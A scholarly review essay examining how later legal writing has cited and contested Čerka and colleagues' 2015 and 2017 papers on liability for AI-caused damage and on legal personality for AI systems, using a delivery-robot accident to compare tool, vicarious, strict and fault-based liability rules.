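# How later scholarship and EU policy have used Paulius Čerka's papers on AI liability and legal personality

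## What the 2015 and 2017 papers argue

Liability law for artificial intelligence (AI) determines who must compensate people when an AI system causes damage. Older rules assume either a person who acts or a product that behaves as its maker designed it, and a system that keeps learning after its release fits neither assumption well. Lawyers have mostly proposed either that a human or company behind the system should pay, or that the law should give the system its own legal status so that it can hold duties itself.

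The Lithuanian lawyers Paulius Čerka, Jurgita Grigienė and Gintarė Sirbikytė published two papers on AI in the journal *Computer Law & Security Review*. *Liability for damages caused by artificial intelligence* (2015) addresses who pays when AI causes damage. *Is it possible to grant legal personality to artificial intelligence software systems?* (2017) addresses whether an AI system could be a legal person. All three worked at the law firm Čerka and Partners, and Čerka and Grigienė were also associate professors of law at Vytautas Magnus University in Kaunas.

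### The legal terms

Under fault-based liability, a defendant has to compensate only if they acted carelessly or intentionally. Osmani (2020), in *The Complexity of Criminal Liability of AI Systems*, explains that negligence, the careless kind of fault, depends on what a reasonably careful person would have foreseen and done. Under strict liability, a defendant has to compensate for damage even without proof of fault. The EU's 1985 directive on defective products, for example, makes a producer pay for damage caused by a defect in its product, however careful it was. Kārkliņš (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence and Civil Liability*, traces the fault model to Roman law and strict liability to the industrial revolution, when steam engines and railways made serious danger part of daily life.

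Vicarious liability, which common-law lawyers also call respondeat superior, is one person's liability for a wrong that another person commits. The standard example is an employer who pays for the harm caused by an employee's careless driving.

Legal personality is the capacity to hold legal rights and duties. Humans and companies have it, which makes them subjects of law. Objects, such as a hammer or a house, are things that subjects own and use.

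### The 2015 argument

Čerka and colleagues define AI as systems that think and act like a human being, or that think and act rationally, and distinguish it from conventional programs by its ability to train itself. A system that stores its own experience may act differently in the same situation, depending on what it did before. It also makes individual decisions and pursues goals. They argue that these abilities make damage possible, because a system that acts on its own will sooner or later do something harmful.

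Someone other than the AI system then has to pay, because neither national nor international law recognizes AI as a subject of law. The system therefore has no duties that a court could enforce.

As a substitute, the authors use the UN Convention on the Use of Electronic Communications in International Contracts. They read Article 12 to mean that the person on whose behalf a computer was programmed is responsible for the messages it generates. They say this agrees with the general rule that the "principal" of a tool answers for the results of using it, because the tool has no independent volition. They call this view AI-as-Tool and conclude from it that vicarious and strict liability apply to the actions of AI "in some cases", not that every AI accident triggers strict liability.

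Treating AI as a tool is inconsistent with vicarious liability, which requires a wrongdoer other than the person who pays, because a tool cannot commit a wrong. If AI is a tool, its user is liable for their own conduct in using it, or strictly liable under a rule of law, but not vicariously liable. Combining the two ideas is common in this literature. Osmani, summarizing the tool view from several authors, puts it under the heading of strict liability, then explains it through vicarious liability, and finally describes AI systems as agents that act on behalf of producers, programmers, sellers or users. The law treats tools and agents differently, and the choice between them determines whether anyone has to judge the machine's own conduct.

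### The step that rests on Article 12

The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL), which prepared the convention, dates it to 23 November 2005. The convention is meant to remove legal obstacles to electronic contracting across borders. UNCITRAL's official edition, *United Nations Convention on the Use of Electronic Communications in International Contracts* (2007), contains the articles and a long explanatory note by the commission's secretariat.

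Article 12 is a single sentence. Under it, a contract that an automated message system concludes with a human or with another such system is not invalid or unenforceable merely because no human checked the individual steps or the result. The article has no rule on who is responsible, and it does not mention damage or compensation.

In paragraph 212 of its explanatory note to the convention, UNCITRAL takes the view that the person "on whose behalf a computer was programmed", whether a human or a legal entity, "should ultimately be responsible for any message generated by the machine". Čerka and colleagues use the same words in the abstract of the 2015 paper, including the parenthesis about natural persons and legal entities, but present them as what Article 12 itself "states". The mistake matters because states that join the convention are bound by its articles, while the note may help a court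 to interpret the treaty but creates no duty by itself.

The surrounding paragraphs of the note partly support the 2015 argument but also raise considerable problems for it. UNCITRAL warns against reading Article 12 as a way to make a computer the subject of rights and obligations, and the authors say the same about the law in general. But paragraph 212 also rejects the comparison between an automated system and a sales agent, and rules out applying the general principles of agency law to such systems. Agency law and vicarious liability are different doctrines, but both need a second actor whose conduct the law can assess, and the commission did not think a message system was one.

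The UNCITRAL secretariat explains in paragraph 211 that the attribution principle assumes a system that can perform only within its preset programming. It then imagines future systems that learn through experience, rewrite their own instructions and act "autonomously and not just automatically". Čerka and colleagues apply the principle to those future systems. UNCITRAL's starting position is that the person on whose behalf a system operates should bear its errors, but it records an argument for softening this when the person could not reasonably have anticipated the erroneous messages. How far that person is responsible may depend on, among other things, how much control they have over the software. The commission found the question too complex for a uniform rule and left it to the courts. The 2015 paper needs the principle to cover unforeseeable behaviour by learning systems, which is the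 hard case in AI liability, but UNCITRAL left that case open.

The two paragraphs also identify the responsible person differently. Paragraph 212 refers to the person on whose behalf someone *programmed* the computer, and paragraph 213 to the entity on whose behalf the system *operates*. For a company that runs its own ordering software, these are usually the same. For a self-driving car, they may well be the manufacturer and the owner respectively. The tool rule holds the user of a tool responsible, which seems to mean the owner.

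Even if a better citation fixed all of that, the 2015 argument would still have a gap between attributing a message and compensating an injury. If a factory's purchasing system orders ten times too much steel, the legal question is whether the order counts as the factory's own. If it does, the factory has a contract and owes the price. But if a robot in the same factory breaks a visitor's arm, the visitor has exchanged no messages with anyone, so there is no offer or acceptance. A court has to ask what caused the injury, whether somebody was careless or strict liability applies, and which losses the law compensates. The 2015 argument relies on the word "responsible", which covers both situations in ordinary English, to move from one to the other.

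The convention applies only to communications about forming or performing a contract between parties with places of business in different states, and it excludes contracts for personal, family or household purposes. UNCITRAL reports that when the drafters discussed how to sanction businesses that fail to make their contract terms available, they considered tort liability (liability for wrongs outside contract) beyond the scope of this kind of commercial-law instrument. The commission has kept to contracts since. In a later document, UNCITRAL describes Articles 12 and 14 as its express recognition of automated contracting, and its list of electronic commerce texts (UNCITRAL, 2026) includes a 2024 Model Law on Automated Contracting.

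The 2015 conclusion could still be right. Lawyers often argue by analogy, and the authors say they turn to Article 12 "in the absence of direct legal regulation of AI". But the analogy needs a reason why the rule for messages should also apply to injuries, and the only reason they give is that a tool has no will of its own. The argument therefore depends mainly on the tool rule, and the treaty adds little to it.

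### The 2017 argument

The 2017 paper came out the same year the European Parliament asked the Commission to consider a status of "electronic person" for advanced robots. Čerka, Grigienė and Sirbikytė write about "systems of artificial intelligence" (SAI) and open with examples meant to show that the topic is not science fiction. Google's self-driving cars had 11 accidents with damage in 1.7 million miles. Robot nurses remind patients to take their medicine but do not make sure they do, which could lead to a death.

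The paper has five sections and begins with the question of what an AI system is. Čerka and his co-authors concede that the field has no agreed definition. In their view, AI systems differ from ordinary programs because they learn on their own and reach different solutions independently of their developer's will. They operate "autonomously rather than automatically", a contrast that the UNCITRAL secretariat had drawn in almost the same words.

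Čerka and his co-authors also consider whether the law needs to recognize AI systems at all. They point to the wider debate about new legal persons, citing the Nonhuman Rights Project's own announcement in April 2015 that a Manhattan court had recognized two chimpanzees, Hercules and Leo, as legal persons. They argue that recognition would make it easier for AI systems to take part in legal dealings. In Osmani's fuller account of their reasoning, AI systems already interact with subjects of law, so the law has to recognize them if it is to define everyone's rights, interests and obligations clearly. She also cites the paper to support the concern that excessive blame could hold back the technology. The abstract of the 2017 paper adds the case of a system that decides in a person's best interests but against that person's will. A simple illustration would be a car that refuses to start for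 its drunk owner, a decision that is awkward to attribute to the owner.

Čerka, Grigienė and Sirbikytė then discuss what a subject is. One definition they quote, from the Oxford English Dictionary, describes subjectivity as the consciousness of one's perceived states. Such a test is hard to apply to software, and they look for an alternative in subjects created by law. Civil-law and common-law systems both recognize two kinds of subject, natural persons and legal entities, and a company is a legal entity even though it has no mind. According to Osmani, Čerka and his co-authors accept that AI systems cannot express their will as humans do, and therefore propose viewing them as artificial subjects of law, by analogy with corporate personality.

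In the last section, Čerka, Grigienė and Sirbikytė go through the elements that make up the legal personality of humans and companies. One element is the ability to acquire rights, but they reject it as a sufficient test because it would recognize far too many subjects of law or far too few. One version of the test would include every living thing capable of feeling.

Their conclusion is more modest than the introduction suggests. They argue that the rights and obligations of AI systems need not match those of other subjects, and write in the abstract that such systems "could only have rights and obligations that are strictly defined by legislators". Their answer to the question in the title is therefore a conditional yes, because personality is possible if a legislature creates it, and only to the extent the legislature decides. They leave the choice of specific rights and duties, including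 the duty to pay for damage, to further research. Osmani's summary, in which recognition is "imperative", fits their case for a new status better than it fits this conclusion.

### A tool or a subject?

Čerka, Grigienė and Sirbikytė describe an AI system in their 2015 paper as a tool without volition. In their 2017 paper, they write that it is not a "mere object" and that technologies such as machine learning, expert systems and neural networks "can no longer be treated as objects". The two descriptions conflict, because a tool is an object.

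Both papers start from the fact that no legal system recognizes AI as a subject, and the 2017 paper asks outright whether this is a temporary state of affairs that should change. On the most charitable reading, the 2015 paper offers judges a stopgap under existing law, while the 2017 paper asks whether parliaments should change that law.

This only partly reconciles the two papers, because changing the law does not change whether a machine has volition. The 2017 paper also makes a claim about the present when it says that AI "can no longer" be an object. Both papers rely on AI's ability to learn from experience and decide alone. The 2015 paper uses this to explain why AI can cause damage, and the 2017 paper uses it to explain why AI has stopped being an object. If those abilities amount to a will, the rule that treats AI as a tool had already failed in 2015. If they do not, it is unclear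 why they should stop a system from being an object two years later.

The comparison with companies is probably a better way to reconcile the 2015 paper's premise with the 2017 paper's conclusion. A company has no will apart from that of the people who run it, yet it is a legal person, so an AI system could lack volition now and still receive personality by statute. But this weakens the 2017 paper's introduction. If personality does not require a will, independent decision-making is no longer much of an argument for it, since a legislature could grant personality even to a simple device such as a thermostat. The case then has to rest on the practical benefits of recognition.

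Vicarious liability fits AI poorly as long as the system is a tool. If a statute made the system a person with duties of its own, the system could commit a wrong, and the company behind it could be vicariously liable in the ordinary sense. The part of the 2015 conclusion that relies on vicarious liability would therefore work better under the law that the authors explore in 2017 than under the law they set out to apply.

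### How often other works cite them

The publisher's page for the 2017 paper listed 72 citing works in a copy stored in April 2024. The university's repository record for the 2015 paper showed one citation on 2 June 2020. The two figures are not comparable because they come from different counters, almost four years apart, and each counter includes only the citations in the index it uses.

A citation count also mixes agreement, criticism and passing mention. Two of the 72 works, both published in *Government Information Quarterly* in 2022, cite the 2017 paper for points that have little to do with legal personality. One, on citizens' satisfaction with public services in India, cites it for the remark that AI services carry risks. The other, on urban sustainability, cites it for the ability of AI systems to draw conclusions about specific situations. Similarly, although Kārkliņš writes about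 civil liability for AI, he cites the 2015 paper when explaining what AI is, for the old question of whether anyone can create intellect artificially.

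## How later authors treat the claims about who pays for AI damage

Čerka and colleagues claim in their 2015 paper that an AI system is a tool, that vicarious liability applies to some of its actions, and that strict liability does too. Later writers on civil liability have argued about all three claims. But Lior (2020), in *AI Entities as AI Agents*, and Kārkliņš both cite the paper for other points, so any agreement with these claims is not evidence that the paper influenced them.

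Lior comes closest to the 2015 paper's conclusion. She argues that the humans behind an AI system should be strictly liable for its accidents, by analogy with an employer's vicarious liability. Yet she cites the paper only twice, both times for the point that AI is likely to cause damage. One footnote is attached to a sentence on whether the human is vicariously or primarily liable, but she doesn't discuss what Čerka and colleagues argue about vicarious liability. The other cites pages 892–93, although the paper runs from page 376 to page 389. Those numbers would fit an article by the lawyer Yavar Bathaee that she also cites, so she may have mixed up the two.

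Two sentences after citing the 2015 paper in passing, Kārkliņš reports the philosopher Nick Bostrom's view that AI systems are not merely tools but potentially independent agents. This view contradicts the paper's main premise, but Kārkliņš does not mention the conflict. In *Subject of Tort Liability for Damage Caused by Artificial Intelligence*, Nikoleishvili (2022) considers which people Georgian law could hold liable. She lists the 2015 paper three times in her bibliography, which suggests that she consulted it, but not that she accepts any of its claims.

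The claims lead to different results even in a simple accident. Suppose a courier company buys a delivery robot that plans its own routes and learns from every trip. The robot starts cutting through a narrow passage beside a school to save time, and there it runs into a pedestrian and breaks her wrist. Neither the company nor the manufacturer had instructed it to use the passage.

### AI as a tool

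On the tool view, the courier company pays because it used the robot and the robot has no will of its own. It is less clear what the pedestrian has to prove. The law usually makes the user of a tool pay for an injury only if he was careless. If the head flies off a carpenter's hammer and hits a passer-by, for example, the carpenter normally doesn't have to pay unless he knew the head was loose or was careless in some other way. If the tool rule that Čerka and colleagues rely on were the whole law, the pedestrian would only have to show that the company was using the robot and that the robot injured her. Calling the robot a tool therefore means that she cannot sue the robot, but it leaves open whether she has to prove that the company was at fault.

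American lawyers had a version of the tool view well before 2015. Lior quotes a comment in the Restatement (Third) of Agency, an influential 2006 summary of American case law, that computer programs are "at present" instrumentalities of the people who use them. If a program malfunctions, even in a way nobody anticipated, the legal consequences for its user are the same as with any other instrumentality. On this view, the pedestrian would have an ordinary claim about a malfunctioning machine, even though the robot had learned its route.

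Lior thinks the comment is out of date. She agrees that an AI system is an instrument in human hands but adds that it is "not only that", and she wants the Restatement amended. Part of her argument is weak because she infers that AI must be legally special from how vigorously scholars discuss it. She gives a better reason elsewhere in the article, describing machine learning as a "black box" that neither the maker nor the user can fully follow. Unlike a carpenter checking a hammer, the courier company cannot tell by inspecting its robot which passage it will take next month.

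Soyer and Tettenborn (2023) address the same question in *Artificial intelligence and civil liability—do we need a new regime?*, without citing the 2015 paper. When what they call a "dumb" machine causes damage, an English court asks whether the people handling it were at fault, or occasionally whether the machine was defective. A handler who took reasonable care to use an apparently sound machine is not liable. If courts apply the same rule to AI, most victims will get nothing unless they can rely on some form of strict liability. Soyer and Tettenborn therefore think victims lose because AI is treated as a mere machine, whereas Čerka and colleagues expect that treating AI as a tool will make somebody pay.

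### Vicarious liability without a wrongdoer

If a human courier had taken the same shortcut and hit the pedestrian with his bicycle, she would have to prove that he was careless, worked for the company and was doing his job at the time. The company would then have to pay even if it was not at fault itself. This may be why the 2015 paper and much of the later literature mention vicarious and strict liability together, as if they were nearly the same thing.

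If a robot replaces the courier, the pedestrian cannot prove the first point, because a tool commits no wrong. This is the main objection to combining the 2015 claims, and lawyers have run into the same difficulty in several fields. Kārkliņš writes that software "does not and cannot" show negligence or intent, and concludes that the general fault rule in Latvia's Civil Law does not work for damage by an autonomous system. Soyer and Tettenborn explain that an English employer is liable for an employee's fault but not for a machine's failure, unless the claimant can show that someone, such as the person who controlled or programmed the machine, was personally at fault. *Liability for harm caused by AI in healthcare* (2023) notes that there is currently no way to determine whether a medical AI system "acted negligently", or how much control a doctor should have over it.

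Soyer and Tettenborn find this result unfair. Two pedestrians could suffer the same injury from the same mistake, and only the one hit by a human courier would receive compensation. They want legislation requiring courts to ask whether the machine's decision would have been negligent if a person had made it in comparable circumstances, regardless of how the machine reached it. If so, whoever is responsible for the machine would pay, even if they had good reason to trust it. The injured pedestrian would have to prove that a careful courier would not have gone through that passage at that speed when children were leaving school, but she would not need to explain the robot's software.

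Under this proposal the court still judges one actor's conduct and makes another pay, as in vicarious liability. The proposal needs a statute, though, which suggests that the 2015 claim goes further than existing English law. The comparison with a human is also imperfect, because robots make different mistakes from people. A robot might brake faster than a cyclist but mistake a glass door for an open path. Kārkliņš reports an alternative from the American law professor David Vladeck, who would ask whether the device performed as well as most devices of its kind can and met its maker's specification. The pedestrian would then need evidence about other delivery robots.

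### Lior's answer: an agent that cannot be liable

Lior avoids the problem by dropping the requirement that the agent be liable first. She treats an AI system as an agent, meaning someone who acts for another person (the principal) and under that person's control. Because a successful claimant could never collect money from this "judgment-proof" agent, the human principal becomes the defendant instead. She stresses that the word "agent" gives the system no rights or duties. She also argues that the rival comparisons, with products, animals, children or slaves, are forms of agency anyway, because in each one a human pays for something that cannot.

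Her account works well for the learned route. An employer can sometimes escape vicarious liability because the employee was on personal business, for example if the human courier had ridden through the passage to visit a friend. Lior argues that an AI system has no personal business, since it serves the purposes people give it whenever it is switched on. She warns instead of "excessive loyalty", where a system does something bizarre or extreme to complete its task. The robot took the shortcut to deliver faster, which is what the company wanted, so the company could not argue that the trip was unrelated to its business.

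Identifying the principal is harder. Lior compares a test from Israeli law, based on who sent the agent on its mission, with the American test, based on who controls the agent. The tests may point to different principals for the robot, because the courier company sent it out but the manufacturer may have more control over how it learns. She prefers the American test and does not want a statute to name the principal in advance. She expects courts to pick designers and manufacturers more often while a technology is new, and owners and operators more often as its use spreads. If there are several principals, each is liable for the whole sum, and the pedestrian can choose whom to sue.

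Lior illustrates this with a security robot that ran over a small child at a California shopping centre in 2016. If the shopping centre owned and operated the robot and chose its patrol path, Lior would probably make the centre the principal. But the designer or programmer would share the liability if they already knew of the malfunction and had failed to update the software. Knowing about a danger and doing nothing is a typical case of negligence, so the court has to consider fault after all when it identifies the principal. Lior expects this to cost no more than a negligence trial, because there are few candidates. That seems optimistic when the companies hold all the records of who trained and supervised the robot.

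Lior does not really preserve vicarious liability. She concedes that, because the AI system cannot be liable, the principal is technically "not vicariously liable but rather primarily liable". If a company's delivery robot injured a pedestrian, this distinction would not matter to the pedestrian, but it might matter to the company. According to Lior, a principal can insure against vicarious liability but not against primary liability for an agent's acts, which fits badly with her argument that principals should pay partly because they can buy insurance. One of the courts she quotes describes the doctrine as passing on an agent's "own legally careless action", but her version has no careless agent and no other test of what the robot must have done wrong. Taken literally, it would make the company pay even if the robot had behaved as well as the most careful courier.

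This makes her scheme a form of strict liability, and she nearly admits this when she writes that readers who reject the agency analogy should still accept the strict liability behind it. Her article therefore supports the 2015 claim about strict liability better than the one about vicarious liability. It also conflicts with the UNCITRAL commentary that Čerka and colleagues started from, which rejects the comparison between automated systems and agents.

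Vicarious liability for AI was still a proposal ten years after the 2015 paper. *Employer's Vicarious Liability for Damage Caused by an AI Worker* (2025) is a comparative study of whether it would be the best rule for employers who use autonomous systems for work that only humans could do before, such as a courier company that replaces its cyclists with robots.

### Strict liability

Strict liability removes the need to judge anyone's conduct, but what the pedestrian still has to prove differs between the two main versions Kārkliņš distinguishes. If the law classes the robot as a source of increased risk, as it does with some dangerous machinery, she has to show that this risk materialized and injured her, and the operator would normally pay. Under product liability, she has to show that a defect in the robot caused her injury, and the producer pays. Čerka and colleagues claim only that strict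 liability applies "in some cases", so the disagreement is about which cases those are.

Lior's main economic argument for strict liability is that it affects how much of a risky activity people choose to do. Suppose delivery robots cause one injury in every 100,000 deliveries even when operated carefully. Under negligence, a careful company pays for none of these injuries, so it has no financial reason to consider them when deciding whether to run ten robots or a thousand. Under strict liability, it pays for all of them, so their cost becomes part of the cost of delivery.

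Lior does not think American product liability does this well, because the claimant has to prove one of three kinds of defect. The robot probably left the factory as its maker intended, which would rule out a manufacturing defect. To prove a design defect, the pedestrian would have to show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk, which is difficult if nobody can explain why the robot chose the passage. The maker can cheaply protect itself against a claim of inadequate warnings by providing a long list of warnings. Lior would keep product liability for claimants who can prove a defect, and add a claim based on agency.

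Soyer and Tettenborn also support strict liability, but only for injury and death. Such losses can ruin a person's life and are often uninsured, whereas property owners have usually insured against damage. If the robot had only crushed the pedestrian's parked bicycle, she would have to show fault, though she could use their test of whether a person would have been negligent. They also limit defendants to those who use or supply AI in a business or other substantial activity, such as running a hospital. The pedestrian could therefore sue the courier company, the manufacturer, or both.

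Even for injuries, Soyer and Tettenborn do not want people to pay for every harm that AI causes, and they call such a rule "entirely unworkable". The AI has to be defective, meaning that it fails to do properly what people can reasonably expect of it and that this failure makes damage to the claimant likely or more likely. A delivery robot that cannot pass people safely in a narrow passage would probably meet this definition. They would also count faults that the AI develops by learning after the sale, although ordinary product liability looks at the product as it was when the producer supplied it. But they keep a defence for defects that nobody could have discovered at the time of production. A manufacturer could argue that no test before the sale would have revealed a route that the robot learned weeks later, so the defence might remove much of the liability that the wider definition adds.

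Kārkliņš is more sceptical. In 2020 he called the use of strict liability doubtful because EU countries had little experience of it for software. He was also unsure whether an algorithm is a "product" and whether an unpredictable decision is a "defect". The revised Product Liability Directive has since extended the definition of a product to software. Kārkliņš also warns that, under any of these rules, a court might treat the system's autonomous decision as an outside cause that breaks the causal link between the human and the damage. The courier company could then argue that the robot's choice of route, not the company's business, caused the injury.

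The tool view helps rebut this argument. If the robot is a tool, its choice of route is part of how the company carries out deliveries, not the act of a third party. Čerka and colleagues use the tool view to explain why somebody should be liable, but it explains this poorly. It is a better reason for not letting a company that is otherwise liable blame its machine.

### Negligence

Where no special rule applies, the pedestrian has to prove that negligence by the courier company or the manufacturer caused her injury. Kārkliņš doubts that this can work for autonomous systems. He argues that if the developer could not foresee the harm, other people were even less able to. He also cites the view that it is unreasonable to find a person careless when the technology was acting on its own.

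A reasonable reply is that the company only needed to foresee that a robot with an incentive to save time would eventually find a dangerous shortcut, not that it would use this particular passage. A careful company might have blocked routes near schools, lowered the robot's speed in narrow spaces or checked new routes before allowing them. If the robot's records showed that it had used the passage for three weeks and nobody had looked at them, the pedestrian would have a fairly good case. If the robot first took the shortcut on the day of the accident and the company had taken sensible precautions, she would probably lose. Someone who thinks fault should matter will accept that result, while Lior would object that it makes the victim pay for the company's new technology.

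One compromise is to keep fault but make the defendant disprove it. Kārkliņš considers the Latvian rule on animals, under which keepers pay for damage unless they prove that they took all the safety measures the circumstances required or that the damage would have happened anyway. If this rule applied to the robot, the pedestrian would have to prove the injury, and the company would have to prove its precautions. He thinks this does not solve the problem, because the company could still escape liability by showing that it had done everything required and could not have anticipated the harm. Soyer and Tettenborn also reject presumptions of fault, because they see no good reason to treat AI differently from other causes of damage. All three seem to underrate how much it would help the pedestrian if the company had to produce its records of the robot.

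Those who want to limit strict liability usually argue that it could discourage useful technology. Soyer and Tettenborn warn that in a field with no history of claims, heavy liability could make developers almost impossible to insure. According to Lior, Bathaee would apply the employer's rule only when AI acts autonomously in a critical role or is likely to impose the cost of its failures on others. Lior replies that these conditions are unclear, and that black-box systems create a high risk for other people whether or not they meet them. The delivery robot supports her point, because delivering parcels is hardly a critical task, yet the people most at risk are pedestrians who never chose to use the robot.

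The pedestrian might also be compensated without anyone being liable. Kārkliņš recalls that in 1928 Vasilijs Sinaiskis, a University of Latvia professor, wrote about losses caused by a technical fault for which no one is to blame. Sinaiskis thought it was wrong to call compensation for such losses liability, and proposed a duty of mutual support in the form of compulsory insurance. Kārkliņš compares this with later proposals for a compensation fund for AI damage. With such a fund, the pedestrian might only have to prove that the robot injured her, and the industry's contributions could pay for her injured wrist.

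## How later authors treat the claim about legal personality

In *Is it possible to grant legal personality to artificial intelligence software systems?*, Čerka, Grigienė and Sirbikytė claim that AI systems which learn and decide for themselves are no longer mere objects, and that a legislature could make them subjects of law. Many lawyers have since written on the same question, but few start from this paper, and none discussed here both cites it and clearly accepts its answer. Osmani comes closest, with a fairly long and sympathetic account of the case for recognizing AI systems, but she is mainly reporting what Čerka and his co-authors think.

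### Readers in Lithuania

Three scholars on a Lithuanian research project list the paper in their references, but reached a different conclusion in 2021. They examined the European Parliament's idea of an "electronic person" from a technical and a legal point of view, and found it premature, and probably inappropriate, to give AI legal personality now. They count autonomy among the main technical features of AI systems, although they think the word raises serious philosophical problems. Čerka and his co-authors argue that a system is no longer an object if it can decide independently. The three scholars accept that AI systems have this ability in a technical sense, but they do not draw the same conclusion from it.

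The three scholars do not think the existing rules are good enough either. Suppose a hospital buys a diagnostic system that relies on another company's data, installs monthly updates and adapts to the doctors who use it. If it misses a tumour in its third year, the patient has to find out whether the original code, the data, an update or the hospital's own settings caused the mistake. Searching complex software for one error is slow and expensive. To decide whether anyone was careless, a court also needs an accepted standard for how such a system should work, and a new technology may not have one. The scholars take these difficulties largely from European Commission reports. They conclude that lawmakers need to depart from traditional theories of liability, especially for algorithms that learn and change on their own.

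This seems a better use of the facts than the one in the 2017 paper. A system's learning after its release helps explain why the patient cannot tell whose mistake it was, but not why the machine itself should owe her money. The citation is weak evidence of the paper's influence, though, because it comes from the authors' own country, where the legal community is small, and from scholars who disagree with them about personality.

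The repository of Vytautas Magnus University, where Čerka and Grigienė taught, also holds *Should fully autonomous artificial intelligence systems be granted legal capacity?* (2018). According to its abstract, every existing subject of law either is a human or acts through humans, and a fully autonomous system would not act through humans. Yet it might be unjust to refuse legal status to a system that shares most of the characteristics of a competent adult. The abstract does not resolve this dilemma or mention Čerka. The shared subject and university suggest that the 2017 paper may have had readers there, but not that they agreed with it.

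### Citations of the other paper

Some authors who write about legal personality cite the 2015 paper on liability instead. Militsyna (2022), in *Legal Personhood for Artificial Intelligence*, takes a description of autonomy from it second-hand. The passage concerns systems that teach themselves from experience and find solutions without a developer's input. Militsyna favours a form of legal personality for AI, but she uses Čerka's work only to explain what AI can do.

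Mejia (2025), in *Persona Ex Machina*, cites the 2015 paper in at least five footnotes. Four support general points about AI: that developers let a system find its own solutions, that a Swedish robot taught itself to flap its wings in three hours, that the engineer Ray Kurzweil expects machines to overtake humans by 2045, and that damage becomes more likely as AI advances.

The fifth footnote matters more because it repeats the 2015 paper's mistake of treating the explanatory note to the UN convention on electronic contracting as if it were Article 12. Mejia cites Čerka and colleagues and another article, writes that Article 12 places responsibility on a computer's owner, and applies the rule to a computer that causes damage while generating messages. A Philippine reader who trusts the footnote would think that a treaty already determines who is liable for that damage.

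### Limited legal personality

Militsyna supports a "truncated" legal personality that would cover certain dealings under civil law, but not criminal or family law. An AI system could therefore be required to pay compensation, but could not marry. The extent of its personality would depend on what the technology can do. Dangerous systems would have to be registered and insured, and would carry a recorder like an aircraft's black box so that investigators could find out why something went wrong.

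Militsyna answers two common objections to legal personality for AI by pointing to companies. The first is that AI lacks consciousness, feelings and intentions, which she says matters only if legal personality is modelled on human beings. The second is that society does not yet recognize AI systems as persons. She asks whether society recognized companies as persons before the law did, and suggests that people may simply have agreed on a useful convention. Her argument is close to the 2017 paper's analogy with artificial subjects of law, which is the most defensible part of that paper, although she draws on other authors to make it.

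Mejia goes as far as drafting a clause that would add to the Philippine Civil Code's list of juridical persons any artificially intelligent entity, physical or not, that has passed the Turing test. In her version, a machine passes if it convinces at least seven out of ten questioners that it is human. This is a strange way to decide who can owe compensation. A chatbot might pass, but a self-driving lorry, which is much more likely to kill someone, would fail because it does not hold conversations. Mejia soon retreats from the clause, warning that legal personality at this early stage could open a "Pandora's box", and prefers that the legislature first pass a separate law on AI.

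Three further works don't cite Čerka, so they can only be parallels to the 2017 paper. Ziemianin (2021), in *Civil legal personality of artificial intelligence*, analyses Polish and European civil law and finds no grounds for giving today's AI legal personality. She leaves the possibility open for systems whose behaviour nobody can predict, if personality is the only way to compensate their victims. She says that nothing in the nature of AI justifies the status.

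Filipova and Koroteev (2023), in *Future of the Artificial Intelligence*, also consider it premature to recognize AI systems as full electronic persons, at least until AI can match human intelligence in general. They reject consciousness as the test for legal personality. Children and, in ancient Rome, slaves were fully conscious but had limited or no legal status, whereas a person in a coma keeps theirs. A legislature that relied on consciousness might also be able to take legal personality away from humans. They suggest treating most AI as property and some systems as "electronic agents", which could perform certain legal acts for an owner. A human would remain responsible for what the agent did.

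Dešić (2025) rejects legal personality for AI most firmly, in *Legal Personhood for AI*. He sees no gap for it to fill, because a court can attribute any harm to the manufacturer or the user. If AI had its own duties, a court would also have to divide responsibility between the system and the user who decides where, when and how it runs. Present law avoids this problem, and nobody has explained how to solve it. He adds that a legal person has to be identifiable, which is difficult in practice because software changes with every update. It is hard to say whether the program that caused an accident in March is still the same "person" when the trial begins in November.

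Dešić does not think that legal theory rules out legal personality for AI systems. One old theory holds that a legal person is a fiction, in which case a legislature may create whatever legal persons it likes. Under a rival theory, a legal person is a real group of humans with a common will, so an AI system could not qualify. He also notes that a foundation, unlike a corporation, consists of assets set aside for a purpose, and those assets could include AI systems. Čerka and his co-authors also conclude in their 2017 paper that a legislature could create such a status, but they and Dešić disagree about whether it would be useful.

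### The empty purse

The main practical objection to AI personality is that an AI may not have enough money to compensate the people it harms. Suppose a statute makes a delivery robot a legal person, and the robot breaks a pedestrian's wrist. Her treatment and lost wages come to €40,000, and the robot has €2,000 in its account. If only the robot owes her compensation, she will get at most €2,000, while the courier company and the manufacturer keep everything the robot has earned for them.

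Militsyna reports this objection from the legal scholar Ugo Pagallo, who warns that manufacturers could use robots as "liability shields", or that robots could violate people's rights without being accountable. Mejia likewise says that makers and users must not hide their wrongdoing behind a machine's separate personality. Lior raised the same problem when she called AI systems "judgment-proof", and she proposed making the human principal pay.

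Mejia suggests that a court could delete an AI system's software, shut the system down for a time, keep it under supervision or make it do community service. Punishing the robot in these ways would not pay for the pedestrian's broken wrist, and it might not deter the courier company, which could install a fresh copy of the same software the next morning.

Supporters of AI personality reply that a company is also an artificial person and has no money until someone provides it. Ziemianin asks whether an AI system would have enough money to pay for the damage it causes. She answers that every electronic person would need its own funds, just as a company starts with money from its shareholders. These funds could come, for example, from compulsory insurance that manufacturers and users pay for.

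In Militsyna's more detailed version, the owner of a dangerous system would have to insure it and also pay regular contributions into a reserve fund until the fund reached an amount set by law. If the robot's insurance covered €30,000 of the pedestrian's loss, the fund would pay the other €10,000 and the owner would have to refill it. The fund would stay with the robot, so an owner could not empty it by selling the machine.

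Another answer, taken from company law, is to keep some of the humans behind the artificial person liable. Ziemianin explains that under Polish law, the managers of a limited liability company are liable for its debts if its assets are not enough. She imagines a register of electronic persons that names people such as the programmers, creators and owners, who would bear part of the liability in a similar way. If a legislature adopted both ideas, the people behind an electronic person would have little protection from liability.

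There would also be little reason to give the system legal personality if the manufacturer and the courier company paid the premiums and answered for whatever the insurance did not cover, since they would be in much the same position as if they had been liable from the start. Dešić makes roughly this point. He thinks legal personality for AI is conceivable only if the system has its own funds, and that compulsory liability insurance would be more efficient. In his view, those who can control the system and would otherwise be liable for it should pay for the policy. Car insurance has been compulsory for decades, although cars are not legal persons. Mejia concedes that her own proposals for insurance and a compensation fund do not require recognizing AI as a person.

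One remaining advantage might be that the pedestrian could sue the robot without working out whether the courier company, the manufacturer or a software supplier was responsible, and the insurers could argue about that afterwards. But making the owner strictly liable would also give her a single defendant, and that rule would be much simpler to write.

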